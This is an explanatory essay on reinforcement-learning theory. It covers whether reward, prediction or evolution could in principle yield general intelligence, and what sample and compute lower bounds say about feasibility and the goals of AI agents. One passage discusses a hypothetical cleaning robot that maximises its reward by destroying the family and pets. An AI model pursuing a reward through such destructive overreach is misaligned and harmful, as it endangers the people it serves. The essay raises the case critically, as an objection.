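# What could train a capable AI in principle, what can do so with finite data and compute, and what this implies for the goals of AI agents

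## Background: two questions about a training method

A training method for an AI system combines a signal, such as a score for winning a game or the next word of a human-written text, with a procedure that adjusts the system to do better by that signal. We can ask two questions about any such method. The first is whether it would produce a given ability with unlimited data and computing time. If so, it is *sufficient in principle*. The second is whether it can produce that ability with the data, time and computation that someone could actually supply. If so, it is *feasible*.

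People often treat these two questions as one. The reward-is-enough hypothesis, for instance, is that maximising reward could by itself produce general intelligence. This is mostly a claim about what is sufficient in principle, so a reader could accept it and still doubt that anyone will ever train a capable agent that way.

### Certain eventually, hopeless in practice

A monkey that presses typewriter keys at random will type any given sentence if it has endless time. Each independent attempt has some chance of producing the sentence, however small, and there is zero chance that an endless series of attempts will all fail.

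*A numerical evaluation of the Finite Monkeys Theorem* (Woodcock and Falletta, 2024) calculates what chimpanzees typing at random could produce in a limited time. Each chimpanzee presses one of 30 keys every second, so a given string of L characters takes about 30ᴸ keystrokes on average. The word "Bananas" takes about 22 billion, so a chimpanzee that types nonstop for a billion seconds, its assumed working life, has roughly a 5% chance of producing it. The 23-character sentence "I chimp, therefore I am" takes about 9.4 × 10³³ keystrokes, or some 3 × 10²⁶ years for a single typist. A constant workforce of 200,000 chimpanzees would almost certainly type it before the heat death of the universe, which the paper assumes is 10¹⁰⁰ years away. They would almost certainly not type the complete works of Shakespeare by then, because the expected number of keystrokes has more than seven million digits.

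The average wait depends heavily on how the typist picks characters. *Shakespeare, Entropy and Educated Monkeys* (Kontoyiannis, 2025) replaces the random typist with one who writes typical English but aims at no text in particular. English is predictable enough that this typist effectively chooses among about 1.8 options for each character, compared with 27 for the random typist. The average wait for "To be or not to be" drops from 4.2 × 10¹⁷ years to about three hours. The same idea returns later as coverage, meaning how much probability a starting model already gives to good responses. For the whole of *Hamlet*, however, the wait only drops from 10^232,784 years to 10^42,277 years, which is still far too long to be practical.

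Unlike a learner, the imagined monkey never improves. Suppose someone rang a bell after every correct letter and the monkey kept each letter that earned a ring. Each letter would take about 30 tries, so the 23-character sentence would take about 690 keystrokes, or under twelve minutes. The keyboard and the target are unchanged, so the speedup comes entirely from how often the typist receives a useful signal and from the typist's ability to build on it.

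Computer science has already shifted from the first question to the second. Alan Turing's generation asked which problems a machine could solve at all. Aaronson (2011) recounts in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that almost every problem people wanted to solve turned out to be computable, and the question became which ones a machine could solve efficiently. He argues that this matters beyond engineering because the gaps between efficient and inefficient methods are usually so vast that they amount to differences in kind, like the gap between reading one 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book. One of his examples comes from a letter the logician Kurt Gödel wrote in 1956. A computer can always find out whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols by trying all 2ⁿ strings of that length. If n is 1,000, the universe will have decayed into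 black holes and radiation long before the search ends.

Theorists usually call a method efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, such as n², and inefficient if it grows exponentially, like 2ⁿ. By this convention, a method that takes 1.00000001ⁿ steps is inefficient and one that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps is efficient, even though the first would be far faster in practice. The field has kept the convention because it has matched practical experience well enough.

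The theory of learning developed in the same way. In 1967 E. Mark Gold proposed a standard close to sufficiency, under which a learner succeeds if it eventually settles on a correct rule. It may guess wrongly any number of times first, and it need never know that it has found the correct rule. Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, proposed a standard close to feasibility. He asked what a learner can acquire in a reasonable number of steps, by which he meant a polynomial number.

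### Agents, rewards and episodes

In reinforcement learning (RL), a system called the *agent* learns by trial and error to raise a numerical reward. At each step the agent observes a *state*, takes an *action* and receives a *reward*, and the world moves to a new state. The agent's *policy* is the rule that maps states to actions, usually a neural network in modern systems. Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot, whose state might be its sensor readings and whose actions are motor commands.

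An *episode* is one run from a starting state to an end, and the *horizon* is the number of steps in it. In chess, an episode is a game, the horizon is its length in moves, and the reward might be 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. The same terms apply to a language model working on a mathematics problem. The state is the text so far, each action adds a token (a word or a piece of one), and the episode ends with an answer that a program can mark right or wrong. Theorists mostly study these situations as Markov decision processes, in which the odds of what happens next depend only on the present state and action. Some real tasks fit this description better than others.

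An agent learns what an action leads to by taking it. Some of its actions therefore have to be *exploration*, taken to find out what happens, including some that don't look best at the time. If the agent only repeats the best action it has found so far, it may never find a better one, but if it only explores, it never uses what it has learned.

### What the learner receives

RL differs from other kinds of training mainly in the information the learner receives. A reward indicates how well the agent did, but not what it should have done. An agent that loses a 40-move game of chess gets a single number at the end, so it has to infer from many games which move lost it the game.

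*Imitation learning* trains a policy to reproduce recorded behaviour. For example, a learner trained on a grandmaster's game receives the expert's move for each of 40 positions. It doesn't have to find good moves by chance, because the record contains them. However, the method requires that somebody can already do the task and has left a record of doing it.

*Next-token prediction* applies the same idea to writing. The learner sees the beginning of a text and assigns probabilities to possible next tokens. The training procedure then compares those probabilities with the token the author wrote. An article of a thousand tokens supplies about a thousand comparisons. The method uses no reward or exploration. Any text can serve as training data, and people have written a great deal of it.

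RL can start from a policy trained with one of these other methods or from a randomly initialised network. *RL from scratch* means the second, with no human examples. It is about as close as AI training comes to the monkey at the typewriter, except that the network changes after a reward. Before its first reward, the network has little information about which actions are better.

### Pretraining, mid-training and post-training

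Developers of language models use these methods in a fairly settled order. In *pretraining*, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token on a large and varied body of text, often trillions of tokens. The resulting *base model* can continue almost any document but has not yet been trained to carry out requests. *Post-training* comes last and includes both imitation of example answers and RL. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the data for this last stage is often orders of magnitude smaller than the pretraining corpus and usually narrower in topic.

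*Mid-training* comes in between, and the term is newer and less precisely defined. According to *OctoThinker* (2025), it reportedly first appeared in an OpenAI job advertisement in mid-2024. It most often means further next-token training on selected data, with code, mathematics and documents in the form of instructions mixed into more general text. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a way to strengthen particular abilities, such as reasoning and handling long documents, while keeping the general ones. It is also commonly used to prepare the model for later RL. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats the stage as an established part of the modern pipeline and cites OLMo 2, an openly documented model that improved after mid-training on curated data.

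The stages of training are not sharply separated. For example, *Reinforcement Mid-Training* (2025) proposes a way to run RL in the middle stage, which most developers have reserved for prediction. The name of a stage is therefore an unreliable guide to what the model learned from, and it is safer to check whether the signal was a reward, an example or the next token.

### Samples, computation and sightings of a reward

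A training method can run short of several things, and abundance in one does not make up for famine in another.

*Sample complexity* is the number of trials or examples a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. In RL the usual unit is the episode. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) counts the episodes an agent needs to find, with high probability, a policy whose expected reward is within a chosen margin of the best possible. Samples are scarce when each one is slow, expensive or dangerous to collect, as in a clinical trial.

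Computation is a separate cost, and Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, shows how far the two can come apart. Suppose a learner must identify a yes-or-no rule, knowing only that it is one of N candidates. Any candidate that agrees with

(1/ε) × (ln N + ln(1/δ))

random examples will, with probability at least 1 − δ, be wrong on no more than a fraction ε of new cases. The number of examples grows only with the logarithm of N. Take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates, an error of 1% and a confidence of 99%, and the formula gives about 70,000 examples, which is a small dataset. But the learner still has to find a candidate that agrees with them all, and checking 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them one by one is Gödel's hopeless search again. For some families of rules a shortcut exists. If the rule is a plain list of conditions that must all hold, the learner can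 begin with every possible condition and strike out each one that a positive example violates. For many richer families nobody knows a shortcut.

RL has gaps of this sort too. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* (Kane et al., 2022) describes a class of RL problems in which a modest number of samples contains enough information to find a good policy, but no efficient algorithm can find one unless the complexity classes NP and RP are equal, which most theorists believe they are not.

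Then there are chances to observe a reward. The monkey is cheap to run, and each keystroke is a sample that costs almost nothing. If the only reward is for the finished sentence, though, the monkey may produce trillions of samples without one that differs from the rest in reward, and a learner in its place would have nothing to learn from. Faster hardware shortens each attempt and leaves the odds of success per attempt where they were. Next-token prediction never meets this difficulty, since every token of text carries a target. (Exploration can be harder as a matter of computation as well: Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2024), in *Exploration is Harder than Prediction*, construct problems for which this is provable, given a standard assumption from cryptography.)

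Calling a method "efficient" therefore means little without specifying which resource it saves. A method that learns a lot from each robot trial may need an infeasible amount of computation between trials. Another may run fast on a simulator but need more episodes than any physical robot could complete before wearing out.

### Lower bounds and observed failures

A method may fail because of the task, the method itself, the budget or the skill of the people who tried it. A failed experiment shows only that one version of a method did not succeed with one budget. A *lower bound* is a proof that no method of a stated kind, including those not yet invented, can succeed with fewer than a given number of samples or steps.

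Servedio's survey describes two families of logical formulas over n yes-or-no variables. For both, the best general learning method known takes time that grows exponentially with k, a measure of the formula's complexity. A formula in the first family is a list of requirements that must all hold, each of which can be satisfied by any of at most k alternatives. Unless k is close to n, any learner provably needs a number of examples that also grows exponentially with k, so no method can avoid the exponential growth. A formula in the second family holds when every condition on at least one of up to k lists is met. Valiant gave a method for learning these formulas in 1984, and four decades later nobody had found a faster one for fixed k or proved that none exists. Forty years of failure by able people is decent evidence that the problem is hard, but a single good idea could still lead to a faster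 method.

Lower bounds also have limits, mostly because each applies only to algorithms or problems of a stated kind. Some bounds cover a single algorithm. Chi and colleagues present one for Q-learning, a classic RL method, which shows that the standard version needs more samples than the task requires, but this bound does not apply to other algorithms. A *minimax* lower bound covers every algorithm, but it concerns the hardest problem in a class. It shows that every algorithm will need at least the stated amount of data or computation on some problem in the class. The problem that an engineer actually faces may be far easier, because it has structure that the worst case lacks. Many bounds on computation, like the result of Kane and colleagues, are also conditional, so they hold only if their assumptions do.

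Success is easier to interpret, because a single training run that produces an ability proves that the method is feasible for that ability with the data and compute the run used, regardless of the worst case.

### Why feasibility bears on goals

An AI agent's *goal* is an outcome that its behaviour is organised to bring about across varied situations. Arguments about what goals AI agents will have often start from an assumption about how the agents became capable. If an agent was trained from scratch by trial and error on a reward, the reward influenced everything it learned, so it is natural to look there for the source of its goals. If the agent first learned to predict what people write, it may already have been able to imitate many human characters and their aims before it received any reward.

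Which picture applies depends on which training methods people can carry out. A method that would need 10²⁶ years of trials to produce a general agent may be of great theoretical interest, but no one can run it, so it will never shape the goals of an agent that anyone builds.

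## Arguments that a single objective would be enough

Several researchers have argued that a learner would become generally intelligent if it pursued one simple objective far enough. The proposed objectives are maximizing reward, predicting the next word of a text, and reproducing successfully.

### Reward in a rich environment

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) hypothesise in *Reward is enough* that intelligence and its associated abilities serve to maximise an agent's reward in its environment. They argue that even a simple goal can demand many abilities in a complicated world. Just to avoid hunger, a squirrel must tell good nuts from bad ones, handle them, choose where to bury them, remember the place and mislead other squirrels about it. Similarly, an agent rewarded for each round pebble it collects needs little more than eyesight and hands to collect a few, but to collect as many as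 possible it would have to understand tides, build quarrying machines and perhaps found a company. The choice of reward may therefore matter little, because many different rewards would call for much the same abilities.

Silver and colleagues claim that language, perception and social skill would appear even if a trainer didn't reward them specifically, for example by rewarding grammatical sentences. Their best evidence is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing itself, with a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the end. Earlier researchers had treated openings, shape, tactics and endgames as separate problems and had struggled to combine them. AlphaZero learned all of them from this single reward and also found new openings.

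Silver and colleagues also conjecture that an agent learning by trial and error in a rich environment would become a successful reward-maximiser. If an agent can keep adjusting its behaviour to earn more reward, they argue, it must eventually develop any ability that its environment repeatedly requires. This is close to true by definition, and the difficulty is in showing that an agent can keep improving in this way. They acknowledge that they offer no theoretical guarantee of sample efficiency, and that environments can be constructed in which learning fails.

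TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) called the hypothesis almost meaninglessly vague, and objected that its proponents mostly repeat that reward is consistent with what we observe. The objection is fair for the squirrel example, since we can describe almost any successful behaviour after the fact as maximising something. It is less fair for AlphaZero, whose designers fixed the reward before anyone knew what the program would learn, although Go, unlike a kitchen, is a closed world with exact rules.

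Silver and colleagues imagine a kitchen robot that is rewarded for cleanliness and so learns to predict mess from conversation and to coax children into making less of it. Glukhov (2022) replies in *Reward is not enough* that the robot could equally well keep the kitchen clean forever by destroying the crockery, the pets and the family. People would have to supply the prohibitions in advance, because a robot can't be allowed to learn by trial and error not to kill. This is a strong objection to building useful robots this way, but a much weaker one to the claim that reward is enough for intelligence, since a robot that could carry out such a plan against resistance would have to be very capable.

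Glukhov also objects that inventions such as block codes are human creations, which trial and error can't produce. An engineer can protect a message against noise by sending it several times, and trial and error could find the best number of repeats. With a block code, the sender instead appends a short computed summary from which the receiver can repair damage. In Glukhov's view, no amount of tuning leads from repetition to this method. By 2026, however, humans were no longer the only source of such inventions. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems have produced faster algorithms for matrix multiplication and a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations can blow up. But those systems were built around language models that had first learned from human text, so they don't show that reward alone would have produced the same results.

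The word "reward" is also ambiguous, because evolution and learning within a lifetime both shape an animal. If evolution is the reward-maximiser, the hypothesis is nearly trivial, because evolution produced us. The hypothesis is doubtful as a claim about learning within a lifetime, since brains also learn by predicting what their senses will report, and genes fix a good deal in advance. Even a single brain can need more than one reward signal. When a young bird is learning to sing, the part of its brain that controls the song should get more reward the better the song sounds, but the part that chooses between practising and looking for food should get more reward for choosing practice the worse the song sounds.

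Richard Sutton, one of the four people who proposed the hypothesis, in effect replied to this objection in an AIhub interview, *What is AI?* (2021): "Reward is enough for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution." An agent may need a model of the world, for instance, but the model is worth building because it helps the agent earn reward. Silver and colleagues likewise allow an agent to learn from other signals, such as predictions of what it will observe, if doing so earns more reward later. This answers the objection but weakens the hypothesis. If reward only defines success, the hypothesis is compatible with almost any way of training an agent, including one that starts with years of reading.

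### AIXI, the ideal reward-maximiser

Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which dates from 2000, replaces the squirrel with an equation. It describes an agent that would maximise reward in an unknown world if computation cost nothing. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the agent's choice at step k as:

aₖ = argmax_{aₖ} Σ_{oₖrₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{oₘrₘ} [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ_{q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ} 2^(−ℓ(q))

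Here a, o and r are actions, observations and rewards, and m is the agent's last step. U is a universal Turing machine, a computer that can run any program. Each program q is a guess about how the world works. It takes the agent's actions as input and outputs observations and rewards, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits.

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum runs over every program that reproduces the agent's whole history and then continues with one particular future. A program q that is ℓ(q) bits long has weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), which is the probability of producing it by flipping a fair coin for each bit. A program of 100 bits therefore counts 1,024 times as much as one of 110 bits. The square bracket holds the total reward in that future. The alternating sums and maxima then work backwards from the end of the agent's life, much as a chess program works backwards from future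 positions. At each step they average over the world's possible responses and pick the action with the best average.

Genewein and colleagues explain that no agent earns more reward than AIXI on average over all computable worlds when simple worlds count for more, though another agent may earn more in a particular world. The premises are that some program could simulate the world, that a reward arrives at each step, and that the agent can compute without limit.

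No computer can meet the last condition. To add up the weights, it would have to determine what every program eventually outputs, and no general procedure can identify the programs that run forever without producing anything further. A weaker requirement, computability in the limit, is that a procedure eventually settles on the right answer, as Gold's learner does. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that AIXI does not meet this requirement either, although Hutter had described it as doing so. One reason is that when two actions are exactly equally good, the procedure may switch between them forever. An agent that only has to come within a fixed margin of the best avoids this problem, and the paper also showed that, with a modified definition of future value, such an agent is computable in the limit.

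That is still very far from a practical method. Genewein and colleagues say that brute-force approximations need very rapidly growing amounts of computation to make steady gains in intelligence. Hutter reports that a much reduced version learned small games, including noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker, without being given the rules.

Even with infinite computation, the weights would still depend on the choice of U, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, an earlier account of the model, treated this dependence as slight. That is true for pure prediction, where changing U changes the number of mistakes by at most a constant. But *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that for an agent that acts, the choice of U can determine what it does.

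The construction takes any computable policy, such as "do nothing", and a U that gives very high weight to one particular world. This world looks normal as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a threshold of 0.01, the agent assigns this world a probability of about 99%, so it expects less than 0.01 from any deviation. It therefore follows the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. It never finds out that deviating would go unpunished, because only a deviation could reveal this. An AIXI with such a prior might predict only every third bit of a sequence correctly and earn a third of the available reward, when random guessing would earn half on average.

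Leike and Hutter accept that this U is unnatural, but nobody has yet found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring that U translate easily into ordinary machines doesn't help much, since this U needs only seven extra bits to run one. More exploration does help, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points to Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true. But Leike and Hutter note that one agent with a guarantee for every choice of U gets it by taking exploratory actions that it rates as very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. So AIXI supports the sufficiency of reward only for an agent that already has reasonable expectations about the world, and the theory does not explain where those come from.

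### Predicting the next token

Human text might be one source of such expectations. Suppose a document contains "4,817 × 392 =" and the learner must predict what follows. Unless it has memorised the product, it can reliably predict "1,888,264" only by doing the arithmetic. The same goes for the next move in a chess record or the next line of a proof. People and events produced the text, so a perfect predictor would have to capture whatever about them affects the words. The argument concludes that, since people have written about nearly everything they do, predicting their writing perfectly would require nearly all their abilities.

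The mathematical ideal for this argument is Solomonoff induction, the predictive half of AIXI. It weighs programs by length in the same way, but only predicts what comes next. Leike and Hutter's paper on computability gives a bound on its errors. If a computable process generates the data, and a predictor that knows the process would make E errors, Solomonoff induction makes at most about E plus a constant multiple of √E. For E = 10,000, the excess is at most about 100 times that constant. Prediction has a firmer theoretical basis than action because the choice of U matters so little for prediction.

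Language models approximate this ideal very roughly. In training, a model receives a penalty of −log₂ p bits for each token, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, so the penalty is 1 bit for a probability of one half and 3 bits for one eighth. The total penalty equals the number of bits to which the model could compress the text. Genewein and colleagues therefore regard pretraining on internet-scale data as universal compression with bounded resources. They take this as some support for the conjecture that today's methods can go far, but call the argument neither complete nor conclusive.

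Learning to predict one token at a time can be enough to solve hard problems if the training text writes out the intermediate steps. Under that condition, *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors Are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) proves that even a very simple predictor, linear in its inputs, can learn to approximate any function that a computer can calculate efficiently. Writing out each carry, for example, breaks long multiplication into easy steps. Human writing often leaves out such steps, however, and no text contains them for problems that nobody has solved.

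Silver and colleagues make the more basic objection that prediction offers no principle for choosing actions. For text, one could reply that writing is full of choices people made, and that a model that predicts an expert's next move can play it. But they also doubt that imitation can go beyond its source. For example, a large record of squirrels gathering nuts is unlikely to contain the information needed to build a nut harvester.

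Experiments can partly show how far a predictor can exceed the people it learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained models on chess games between players rated at most 1,000 and found that the models could play at about 1,500 if they chose their most probable moves instead of sampling moves in proportion to their probabilities. Suppose players find the good move 40% of the time and otherwise spread their choices evenly over six bad ones. A model that samples in proportion also plays the good move 40% of the time, but a model that always picks the likeliest move plays it every time, because each bad move has a probability of only 10%. When most players share a mistake, this method repeats it. A model trained on games between players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them, which Zhang and colleagues attributed to less diversity in the data. The gain also depended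 on a rule for selecting moves, which is separate from prediction itself.

### Evolution as an existence proof

Both kinds of argument so far concern ideals or partial successes, whereas evolution is a complete success. Natural selection produced human beings through differences in survival and reproduction alone, with no teacher or text. Silver and colleagues count reproductive success as one possible reward signal, which would make evolution the largest reinforcement learning run ever.

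In *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), a draft report on when transformative AI might arrive, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation animal nervous systems have performed over the course of evolution. She assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any one time and that each nervous system performed about 10⁴ operations per second, roughly what she assumed for a tiny worm. That makes 10²⁵ operations per second in total, or around 10⁴¹ operations over about a billion years (a little more than 10¹⁶ seconds).

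For comparison, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run it had recorded in 2025, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Genewein and colleagues report that the largest runs have grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. At that rate, the largest run of 2026 would use about 2 × 10²⁷ operations, and evolution would have used about fifty trillion times as many. If growth continued at the same rate, and money, chips and electricity kept pace, training runs would match evolution's total in about 23 years.

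Cotra's figure of 10⁴¹ could be far too low or far too high. It covers only nervous systems, and rerunning evolution on computers would also require simulating bodies, weather, predators and food. But evolution works by blind variation and passes on very little information per generation, so a designed method might need far less computation.

Glukhov disputes that evolution maximises reproductive success. He points out that plants dominate the Earth by weight without being clever, that primates moved from litters to single births, and that most genetic change is neutral. He describes evolution as an undirected exploration of traits and resources. If he is right, evolution is poor evidence for the power of *maximising* anything, though it still shows that selection without a teacher can lead to intelligence.

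Evolution shows this for only one planet, though, and we could not have found ourselves on a planet where it failed. Even if intelligence arises on only one habitable world in a billion, the inhabitants of that world will look back on a success. In that case, 10⁴¹ operations is the computation evolution used on a lucky planet, and it would typically need far more to produce intelligence. Crows and octopuses offer some reassurance, because their lineages separated from ours hundreds of millions of years ago and became quite good at solving problems, which our own existence did not require. But neither developed science, so they are evidence only that evolution can repeat some of the steps towards human intelligence.

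### More than one objective would do

"Enough" means something different in each of these arguments. For Sutton, reward is enough to define the problem. In the case of AIXI, reward is enough given infinite computation and a sensible prior. Prediction is enough to acquire the abilities that show in text, but a further rule is needed to turn forecasts into actions. Selection for reproduction was enough once, but it took more resources than anyone can currently supply.

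These claims are compatible, and with unlimited resources each objective can even be converted into the other. AIXI becomes a good predictor if it is rewarded for each correct forecast and maximises only the next step's reward. Genewein and colleagues cite recent work showing that the predictor could in principle do most of AIXI's hard computation, with planning added. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows that AIXI does not need a reward. It generalises AIXI to any continuous utility function, meaning any smoothly varying score over possible histories, and proves that an optimal policy still exists.

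Even if all of these arguments are correct, they are therefore not a reason to train an agent on reward rather than on text. That choice has to depend on how many trials and how much data and computation each method needs.

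## Theorems on how much trial and error reward learning needs

Suppose a combination lock takes H turns, with A possible positions at each turn. An episode is one attempt at the whole combination, and the reward is 1 if every turn is right and 0 otherwise. With ten positions and 20 turns there are 10²⁰ combinations, so a learner that tries them at random needs about 10²⁰ episodes on average. At a million episodes per second, that would take about three million years. Never repeating a failed combination would only halve the average.

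Suppose the lock also gives a small reward after each correct turn. Each turn then takes at most ten tries, so the whole combination takes at most 200 episodes. Much of the theory of sample complexity in RL is an attempt to work out which tasks resemble this lock and which resemble the one that gives a reward only when it opens.

### What the learner can recognise

Extra rewards make the lock easy, and so does letting the learner see where it is. Suppose the only reward comes when the lock opens, but a window shows the number of correct turns so far, and a wrong turn jams the lock until the next episode. The learner can now distinguish 21 states: zero to 19 correct turns, and jammed. With ten actions in each, there are 210 pairs of state and action to try. A systematic learner repeats the route it already knows and then tries an action it hasn't taken there before. Each episode tests at least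 one new pair, so the lock opens within 210 episodes.

Even with the window, a learner that picks its actions at random still opens the lock only once in 10²⁰ episodes. Many practical RL methods explore mainly by adding randomness to their actions, which is one reason video games with rare rewards, such as Montezuma's Revenge, were so hard for them.

Systematic exploration also fails if every sequence of actions leads to a different state. Suppose the lock's window shows only the positions the learner has chosen so far. The lock then has 10²⁰ possible final states, and each failed episode rules out only one combination. If the maker chose the combination at random, no learner, however clever its algorithm, has more than an n/Aᴴ chance of finding it within n episodes, so it takes about Aᴴ/2 episodes to have an even chance. A language model is in much the same situation, because different choices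 of tokens produce different texts.

### Environments with a short list of states

When the learner can list all the states, theorists know quite precisely how many episodes it needs. Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, considered environments with S states, A actions and H steps. The reward at each step is between 0 and 1, so an episode can pay up to H in total, and the odds of moving from one state to another may differ from step to step. Suppose an algorithm always finds a policy within ε of the best possible total, with probability at least 1 − δ. Then in some environment of this kind it needs, on average, at least

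(1/3456) × (S × A × H³ / ε²) × ln(1/δ)

episodes. For 14 states, ten actions, 20 steps, a margin of 0.5 and 95% confidence, this is about 3,900. Theorists usually drop the constant and the logarithm and say that the bound is of order SAH³/ε². If the same odds apply at every step, H³ becomes H². (Some papers instead rescale rewards so that a whole episode pays at most 1, which turns H³ into H.) An existing algorithm needs a number of episodes of the same order, so the bound can't be raised much.

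The proof uses an environment in which one choice is slightly better than many others. The agent waits in a starting state for up to a fixed number of steps, then follows a branching path to one of many endpoints and takes an action. It then enters either a good state, which gives a reward of 1 at every later step, or a bad state, which gives none. The two are equally likely, except that one combination of moment, endpoint and action, unknown to the agent, makes the good state slightly more likely. There are about H × S × A such combinations. Since the good state gives rewards for a number of steps proportional to H, an advantage of ε in total reward corresponds to a difference of only about ε/H in the probability of reaching it. Distinguishing a coin with that much bias from a fair one takes about (H/ε)² tosses, and multiplying this by the number of combinations gives the bound.

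This bound grows in proportion to S, which makes it useless for most interesting tasks. A text of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁹⁴ possible states, yet RL can train a model to write 20-token answers. The bound is for learners who know nothing about how the states are related, so what they learn in one state may be irrelevant in the next. A chess player, by contrast, who has learned not to leave a queen undefended doesn't have to learn it again in each new position.

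### Why a good representation is not enough

Theorists have therefore asked what happens when the learner has a good way of describing states. They usually study the *optimal value function*, Q\*(s, a), which is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts perfectly afterwards. An agent that knew Q\* could act perfectly by choosing the action with the highest value in each state.

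Suppose that Q\* is *linear* in d known features:

Q\*(s, a) = θ₁φ₁(s, a) + … + θ_dφ_d(s, a)

The features φ are numbers that describe the state and action, and θ is a list of unknown weights. In chess, the features might count the pieces left after a move, with weights of 9 for a queen and 5 for a rook. The learner has to find only d weights, however many states there are. If it could measure Q\* directly, linear regression would find them from a modest number of measurements. This raises the question of whether RL could also find them in a number of episodes that grows only polynomially with d and H.

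Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, showed that this hope fails when Q\* is only nearly linear. If the error is of order √(H/d) and the total reward is between 0 and 1, the learner may need a number of episodes that grows exponentially with H. This is true even if nothing in the environment is random and the learner knows where every action leads, so only the rewards are unknown.

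This is because the combination lock can have a nearly linear value function. A space of d dimensions can hold only d directions that are exactly perpendicular to one another, but exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular, so we can give each branch of the lock its own direction as its features. Weights that point along the correct branch's direction then produce a value near 1 on that branch and near 0 everywhere else. These weights describe the lock compactly, but the learner must still search for the correct branch. Du and colleagues also proved an exponential bound for the case where a linear rule scores the best action in every state above the others by a clear margin.

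A learner may need a number of trials that is exponential in d or H, whichever is smaller, even when the representation has no errors and Q\* is exactly linear. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020) proved this in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*. The result holds for a learner with a simulator in which it can try any action from any state. The only randomness in their construction is in the reward at the last step, where the best action is better than the others by an exponentially small amount, so the noise hides the difference. Without any randomness, exact linearity is enough for an algorithm from 2013 to choose badly at most d times, over any number of episodes.

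Learning is obviously hard when the best action is only slightly better than the others. *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (Wang, Wang and Kakade, 2021) therefore excludes this case by requiring the best action in every state to beat all others by at least 1/24. The lower bound on the number of trials is still exponential for a learner without a simulator.

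Their construction is a game with m rooms and m actions, each named after a different room. The agent starts in a random room, and one secret action is the best in every room. The action named after the agent's current room gives a reward of 1/8 and ends the game. In every other room, the secret action gives a reward between 1/6 and 1/2 and ends the game. All remaining actions give a small negative reward and either move the agent to the room they name, with a probability of at most one half, or end the game. The rewards and probabilities come from the angles between m nearly perpendicular vectors, one for each room, and are chosen so that Q\* is exactly linear in d + 1 known features. The unknown weights amount to the secret action's vector.

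Before the last step, the agent can learn about the secret action only by trying actions one at a time, like combinations on the lock. At the last step, the reward for almost any action would reveal something about the secret vector, but the agent seldom gets that far. With d = 10,000, the game can have about 10¹⁵ actions. If it lasts 50 steps, the agent's chance of reaching the last step is at most about 2 in 10¹⁵. Learning the secret in either way therefore takes an enormous number of episodes.

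With a simulator, the learner could start at the last step, take about d + 1 well-chosen measurements and solve for the weights. Being able to restart from any state can thus exponentially reduce the number of trials needed. Game designers and programmers often have this ability, but someone training a robot or negotiating with a customer usually doesn't.

Both constructions need a number of actions that grows exponentially with d, which limits what they imply for tasks with few actions. *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2023) reports that later work extended the exponential bounds to problems where the number of actions is polynomial in d, provided that the learner sees the features only of states it has visited.

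### Enough data but too much computation

All the bounds so far are *statistical*. The learner lacks information, and unlimited computing power between episodes wouldn't help.

The 2022 result of Kane and colleagues is *computational*. The samples contain enough information, but processing it may take too long. The result applies to environments with two or three actions, predictable moves and noisy rewards, in which both Q\* and the value of each state under perfect play are linear in known features. To show that the computation can be hard, they built an environment from a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of conditions on yes-or-no variables. Each condition gives required values for three variables and is met if at least one of them has its required value. Solving the puzzle means deciding whether some assignment of values meets every condition.

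Each state is an assignment of values to the variables. The agent sees a condition that the assignment violates and chooses which of that condition's three variables to flip. At least one of the three must have the wrong value, so the agent can always move closer to the solution. It receives a large reward for reaching the solution and almost certainly nothing otherwise, so a good policy solves the puzzle. The environment's rules encode the conditions, which determine the solution, so the agent has the information it needs. It still has to work out the answer, and a method that did this quickly in every such environment would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

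This argument depends on the assumption that 3-SAT is hard. The main 2022 theorem assumes that NP ≠ RP, which nobody has proved. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, and RP is a class of problems that algorithms using random choices can solve in polynomial time. If the two classes were equal, a computer could find solutions about as easily as it checks them.

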